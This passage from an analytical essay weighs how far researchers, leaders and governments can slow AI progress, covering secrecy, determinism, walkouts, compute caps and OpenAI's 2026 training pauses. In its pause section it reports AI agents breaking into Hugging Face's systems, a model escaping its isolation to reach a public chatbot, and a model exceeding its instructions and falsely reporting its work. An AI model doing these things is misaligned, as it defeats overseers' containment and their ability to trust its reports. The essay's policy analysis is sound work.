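The few-ideas view may also apply to alignment. If the result has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an alignment breakthrough worth two years, and half of that head start would survive, publishing gains another 7.3 days of safety progress. That brings the total to 9.3 days, more than any of the accelerations in the table. Someone who thinks rare insights drive capability therefore has a strong case for secrecy only if they also think alignment works differently, or that this result is more likely to help capability.

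Replaceability changes which choice is better only if it differs between the two fields. If rivals are twice as fast in both, so that each k is halved, the benefit and the harm are also halved, and the better choice stays the same. If someone else would have done the work anyway, that is therefore a reason to care less about the decision, but not a reason to publish.

The researcher could also share the result privately. Suppose private sharing gives half the safety benefit, or one day, and a leak would cause the full acceleration without adding to safety. For a large idea that others wouldn't soon find, private sharing is better than complete secrecy if the chance of a leak is below 1/7.3, or about 14 per cent. If each person is 99 per cent reliable, the group can have at most 14 members. A community of 300, closer to what Soares had in mind, would need each member to be 99.95 per cent reliable.

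## What leaders and groups can change

By the estimates so far, one researcher's decision usually moves the arrival of advanced AI by hours or days. Chief executives, governments and large groups of researchers control far more labour, money and compute, but some people think that even they can change very little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anybody decides now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, and they end the essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. So they have a commercial reason to tell engineers that refusing such work is pointless. This is a good reason to check each step of their argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

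They start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope until somebody had learned to grind lenses. Their main evidence that this sequence is fixed is multiple discovery. They add an example from AI, inferring from Nvidia's revenue that enough chips to train a model like GPT-4 existed only from about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also point out that isolated civilisations converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, professional armies and cities laid out on grids, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

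Barnett and colleagues argue that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, though they concede that people may be able to delay it or regulate its use. People seem to have decided against nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues say countries could give up nuclear power without losing much because coal, oil and gas do the same job. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else has the same effect, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. They accept that cloning appears to be a real counterexample, but say that a country would wait decades or centuries for any advantage from it, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

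That concession matters a great deal for timelines. The absence of cloning for a generation is little evidence about whether it will ever arrive, but a delay that long would be enormous for advanced AI. Separate civilisations can also converge on the same invention at very different times. Writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years after it appeared in Mesopotamia. Nuclear weapons also support the argument less than they first seem to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Governments probably did a lot to limit their spread, even though they failed to abolish them.

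*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) disputes the premise as well as the conclusion. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and the Incas used llamas to carry loads but not to pull carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine to predict astronomical events in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex for about 1,500 years. These cases show that an invention can come very late, or go unused, in a society that has all the ingredients. They are a poor guide to how long delays in AI might last, because many rich companies are looking for the next improvement.

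Drago also complains that nothing could refute the theory. If people successfully hold a technology back, a determinist can always say that its advantages weren't decisive. This objection is fair to the essay as written, but Barnett and colleagues could answer it by listing in advance the technologies they think nobody can stop.

Other critics accept more of the essay's determinism. In keller's *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist agrees that technology largely shapes society, but notes that the essay offers no real argument that full automation will turn out well. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, thinks the essay overlooks the possibility that humanity will get better at acting as a single agent. He says a civilisation that could do so could choose which technologies to develop, but admits that humanity isn't very coordinated now. It may not become coordinated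 enough in time for AI.

### From "it will come" to "it doesn't matter"

Even if full automation is certain, its date may not be fixed. The essay itself says the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it. If engineers can hasten it by joining Mechanize, they can also slow it by staying away. Drago compares the essay's position to that of Marx, who called revolution inevitable and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone can consistently believe that an event is certain and that its date is open. But then the event's certainty is no reason to bring it forward. Whether to do so depends on whether people would use the extra time well.

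Barnett's own forecasts suggest they could. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three. If that happens, it will matter a great deal whether people own shares in the automated economy or can vote for a government that will tax it. Such arrangements take years to set up, and two countries that automate everything in the same year could have very different outcomes depending on whether they have them in place.

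The form of a technology may also depend on accidents early in its history. Economists call a process path-dependent when early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described an example from computing that she called the "hardware lottery". A research idea can beat a better one because it suits the chips and software people already have.

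For decades, neural networks were a poor match for the available hardware. Researchers had most of the main methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Companies then developed graphics chips for video games, which happened to be good at the calculations neural networks need. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, a team led from Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

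Companies now design chips around the Transformer's calculations, so a new architecture has to compete on hardware built for the Transformer. This would put an architecture that was easier to understand or control at a disadvantage, even if it would have been just as good with a decade of investment. People who want a different kind of AI therefore have more influence early on than they will later.

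Differential development is a policy of changing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that dangerous technologies be slowed down and the ones that protect against them sped up. The order can be easier to change than the dates. Suppose an AI that can break into most software is due in 24 months, and tools that repair the same faults automatically are due in 30. If companies delay the AI by three months and finish the tools four months early, defenders get the tools a month before the attack becomes possible.

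Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised while it was still uncompetitive. Solar panels have become roughly 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling of total production. At that rate, a technology that starts at three times its rival's price needs about five doublings, a 30-fold increase, to match a rival whose price stays the same. Somebody has to cover the difference until then, and Drago wants investors to do this for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He too has a commercial interest, since his company, Workshop Labs, builds such AI.

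The example shows that governments can change the order in which technologies are developed, but solar panels and coal plants share little technology, whereas AI that assists people and AI that replaces them use the same underlying models. A better model for one purpose is usually better for the other, so subsidising assistants might bring full automation closer. Differential development should work better for technologies that do little to improve general-purpose models, such as automatic repair of old software or ways of verifying an agreement between countries.

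### Researchers, budgets and the bet on scaling

Researchers can choose what to work on, but they don't control the funding. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that researchers hold more power than people think, because very few of them can improve the most capable models and a laboratory that loses them may not survive. The article also describes the limits of this power. Leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars for a single model, an employee acting alone may be unable to stop a release, and others replace those who resign.

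The article's most striking example is from OpenAI, where staff forced the company to reinstate its chief executive, Sam Altman, after the board dismissed him in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. But their threat was credible largely because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they could continue the same work with its money and compute. Staff who wanted to stop the work would not get such an offer.

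OpenAI's decision to train larger and larger language models shows how much a leader's choice can matter. GPT-3, which the company described in May 2020, was about ten times as large as any earlier published model that used all its weights at once. But several companies were already moving toward larger models.

| Date | Model | Developer | Weights (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 |
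| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 |
| December 2020 (published a year later) | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 |

The size of the largest language model grew elevenfold in the year before February 2020. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size around the end of January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did. Gopher was finished before that projected date.

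But eight months is probably too low an estimate of the bet's effect. Nvidia had built its model by enlarging GPT-2's design, so OpenAI had already influenced the trend before GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher after OpenAI had shown that a model of this size could do new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Google's own research division took 23 months to publish a larger model of the same kind, and it also knew by then that the approach worked. Without OpenAI, a delay of one to two years seems plausible, and it could have been longer.

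The knowledge and compute needed to build GPT-3 were also available outside OpenAI. Baidu had published its scaling results in 2017 but didn't build anything like GPT-3. DeepMind had enough compute, since by OpenAI's estimates its Go program AlphaGo Zero used about half as much in 2017 as GPT-3 did in 2020. But neither company decided to use that much compute on predicting text. OpenAI's researchers made the case for doing so, but they also needed Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and built the computer used to train GPT-3.

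Drago argues that such decisions have a much larger effect. He counts Google's publication of the Transformer paper, the donations that founded OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT among the choices that have brought general intelligence decades closer. His evidence is that experts' timelines have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But experts may have shortened their forecasts because they had underestimated the technology, in which case general intelligence was already closer than they thought. If a bet as large as GPT-3 brought large language models forward by a year or two, and companies would have made up part of that time with better chips, many such decisions would be needed to add up to decades.

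### Leaving together

If leaders have so much more influence than individual researchers, researchers might do better by acting as a group. In the earlier example, permanently losing one of 5,000 researchers delayed a goal five years away by an hour and three-quarters. If 500 left, the same formula gives a delay of 38 days, which is hardly more than 500 times the effect of one departure. The formula alone therefore gives a group no special advantage.

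The advantage comes from making replacement harder. If companies could replace all 500 with newcomers who were 80 per cent as productive, the delay would be about a week. They probably couldn't, because few people have the skills and the new staff would have nobody to learn from. The delay also depends heavily on who leaves. If 1,000 of the 5,000 do 82 per cent of the work and half of those 1,000 leave without being replaced, the delay is about six months.

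*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* is a 2026 proposal meant to solve the problem that no researcher wants to be the only one to leave. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing capability for K months if at least N employees of every leading company made the same promise. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, and until then would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the company. The idea comes partly from synthetic biologists, who agreed to stop work on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

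The condition removes the risk of stopping work alone, but other risks remain. Employers might dismiss researchers who stop work, and those in the United States on employment visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. Organisers would also have to check where people work without alerting their employers. Requiring signatures from every company makes the pledge more likely to fail. The proposal lists seven companies, and if each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21 per cent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies raises this to 33 per cent, but allows those companies to continue their work.

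Even a successful walkout might not delay AI for long. In the worked example, if half of all researchers stopped for six months while compute kept growing, the field would fall about 22 days behind. A reader of the proposal suggested that capability may depend more on resources than on researchers, and estimated that the companies least likely to cooperate were two to five months behind the leader. If those companies kept working, they could reach the leader's old position within months, and a longer pause by the others would then do little to hold back the most capable system. The better argument for the proposal may be political, because hundreds of people risking their jobs would influence a government more than another open letter would.

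In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies without waiting for anyone else. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their goal of releasing the next model. Bengio invites researchers to join independent organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He concedes that people inside the companies have much more information and far greater resources for doing good.

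Bengio was partly responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Coxon said that colleagues who fear human extinction keep building AI because they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. Coxon also described people as resigned to the race and simply trying to make their own work safe. If enough researchers believe that nobody can slow AI, few will try, which makes the belief partly self-fulfilling.

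Some researchers share Coxon's fears but have stayed. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important Anthropic employees publicly endorsed the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence. The case for staying is that if such people left, the company would still build its models, but with fewer staff who know what could go wrong and are willing to say so.

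That case is stronger for safety researchers than for those who make models more capable. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers care a great deal about safety, and half of them leave in response to Bengio's call. The company loses 10 per cent of its researchers but 50 per cent of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release. If the 100 who leave all worked on safety, capability research may hardly slow down. If they trained new models, as Coxon did, capability research loses more and the internal safety work continues.

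When safety researchers leave an AI company, the loss is smaller if they take up similar work elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains a move to METR by arguing that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. Rai (2026) reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* that Benton wants companies to disclose safety incidents and their progress towards self-improving AI, and to let independent assessors check that they meet minimum standards. An evaluator can influence several companies at once, but only if they grant access or a government requires them to.

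An earlier appeal asked less of employees, and many more of them signed it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Its premise is that the pressure on each company and country keeps it from slowing down alone. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how soon a slowdown might be necessary.

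They disagreed about deliberate pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought it could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist involved in the dispute over ChatGPT, hoped that laboratories would start designing pacing mechanisms before the government did.

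The letter is unusual because people who control compute signed it alongside their staff. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea in statements. A chief executive, unlike an engineer, could order a pause, so a chief executive's signature is evidence that leaders want a way to slow down together, though signing committed none of them to do so.

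### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI did slow down on its own three weeks later. During a test in July, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to research. Training then resumed under tighter controls, but much of the work on Astra, the next major model, stayed suspended, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

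In the second pause, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a model in training got around its isolation and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but that stopping the run took about two and a half hours. OpenAI separately cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model, because the model sometimes exceeded its instructions and gave false accounts of what it had done.

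Together the pauses lasted about 25 days. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for that long would lower the Epoch index by about one point, which is too little to detect when the uncertainty in a leading model's score spans more than six. There is no obvious gap in the releases either. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied a record that was above the trend line. Without the pauses, these models might have come earlier or been better, but nothing published so far shows by how much.

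Any lasting delay is more likely to appear in later models. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, but that the August slowdown would affect later releases. The same article reports that some commenters suspect laboratories could use safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is for safety or to cover a failed run. OpenAI was also short of compute. By September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity for existing ones, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of compute gives up less by pausing training, because its customers can use some of the idle chips.

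New safety rules could delay progress more than the pauses, because even a modest rule can keep slowing work after a pause has ended. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the compute of the work it covers. Suppose every experiment at every company needed that much extra compute, and that compute has a weight of 0.6 in the production function. Software would then improve about 10 per cent more slowly, and a goal five years away would come more than three months late. The actual delay will be much smaller, since the monitoring doesn't cover everything and applies at only one company.

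A company that pauses alone mostly just loses its lead. Google would have reached GPT-5's level about three and a half months after OpenAI, so a pause by OpenAI alone would not have delayed the field for long. Altman seems to have drawn the same conclusion, because according to Siddiqui, he told staff in September that he was considering a pause coordinated with rivals.

### Limiting compute or limiting research

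A government that wanted to slow every company could limit the compute they use or the research they do. A draft treaty from researchers at MIRI would do both. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, as the draft assumes, a run at the cap could match a run of 10^26 FLOP after about 4.2 years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on algorithms, a step the draft itself calls "controversial and normally a bad idea".

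Forethought thinks the case for that restriction is weaker if the most important ideas are scale-dependent. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it compares two estimates of algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, so the compute needed halved about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, a halving every 13 months. Under a cap, compute stays constant, so the slower rate is the better guide.

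| Fall in compute needed, at constant scale | Time for a 10^24 run to match a 10^26 run |
|---|---|
| 3-fold a year (the draft treaty's assumption) | 4.2 years |
| 1.9-fold a year (a halving every 13 months) | 7.2 years |
| 1.6-fold a year (the competition to train small models) | 9.8 years |

The cap may hold for longer than even the middle row shows, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, and companies can't switch to it again. But these figures measure only how well models predict text. Anson Ho's much less certain estimate for capability as a whole was tenfold a year, and at that rate the cap would hold for only two years. That estimate comes from a period when compute was growing, and it includes gains from better data and later training, some of which would continue under a cap.

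The opposite policy would let compute grow while slowing research. Forethought discusses a proposal called *AI 2040*, under which training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. It doubts that governments could prevent discoveries, because scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice, and more valuable, as experiments grow. If an idea's advantage grew 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did in small experiments, a threefold advantage at 10^26 FLOP would become more than 500-fold at 10^32. Nobody knows whether such growth would continue that far. If it did, the reward for breaking the rules would rise every year that the restrictions held.

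Compute is also easier to police than research. Large training runs need a great deal of electricity and thousands of chips, which few companies make. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell whether a researcher has had an idea. AI agents make research even harder to police, since a company can use them to do research without employees. Neither policy is easy to enforce across borders.

The case for relying on a compute cap depends on future ideas resembling past ones. Steven Byrnes expects a new, brain-like approach that would need far less compute than language models. If he is right, the important experiments might fit below a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and the cap would not stop them. Forethought itself says that past algorithms may be a poor guide to those possible at other scales. A government that took Byrnes's forecast seriously would have a reason to restrict research too, even though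 a small team could then do the banned work on unmonitored hardware.
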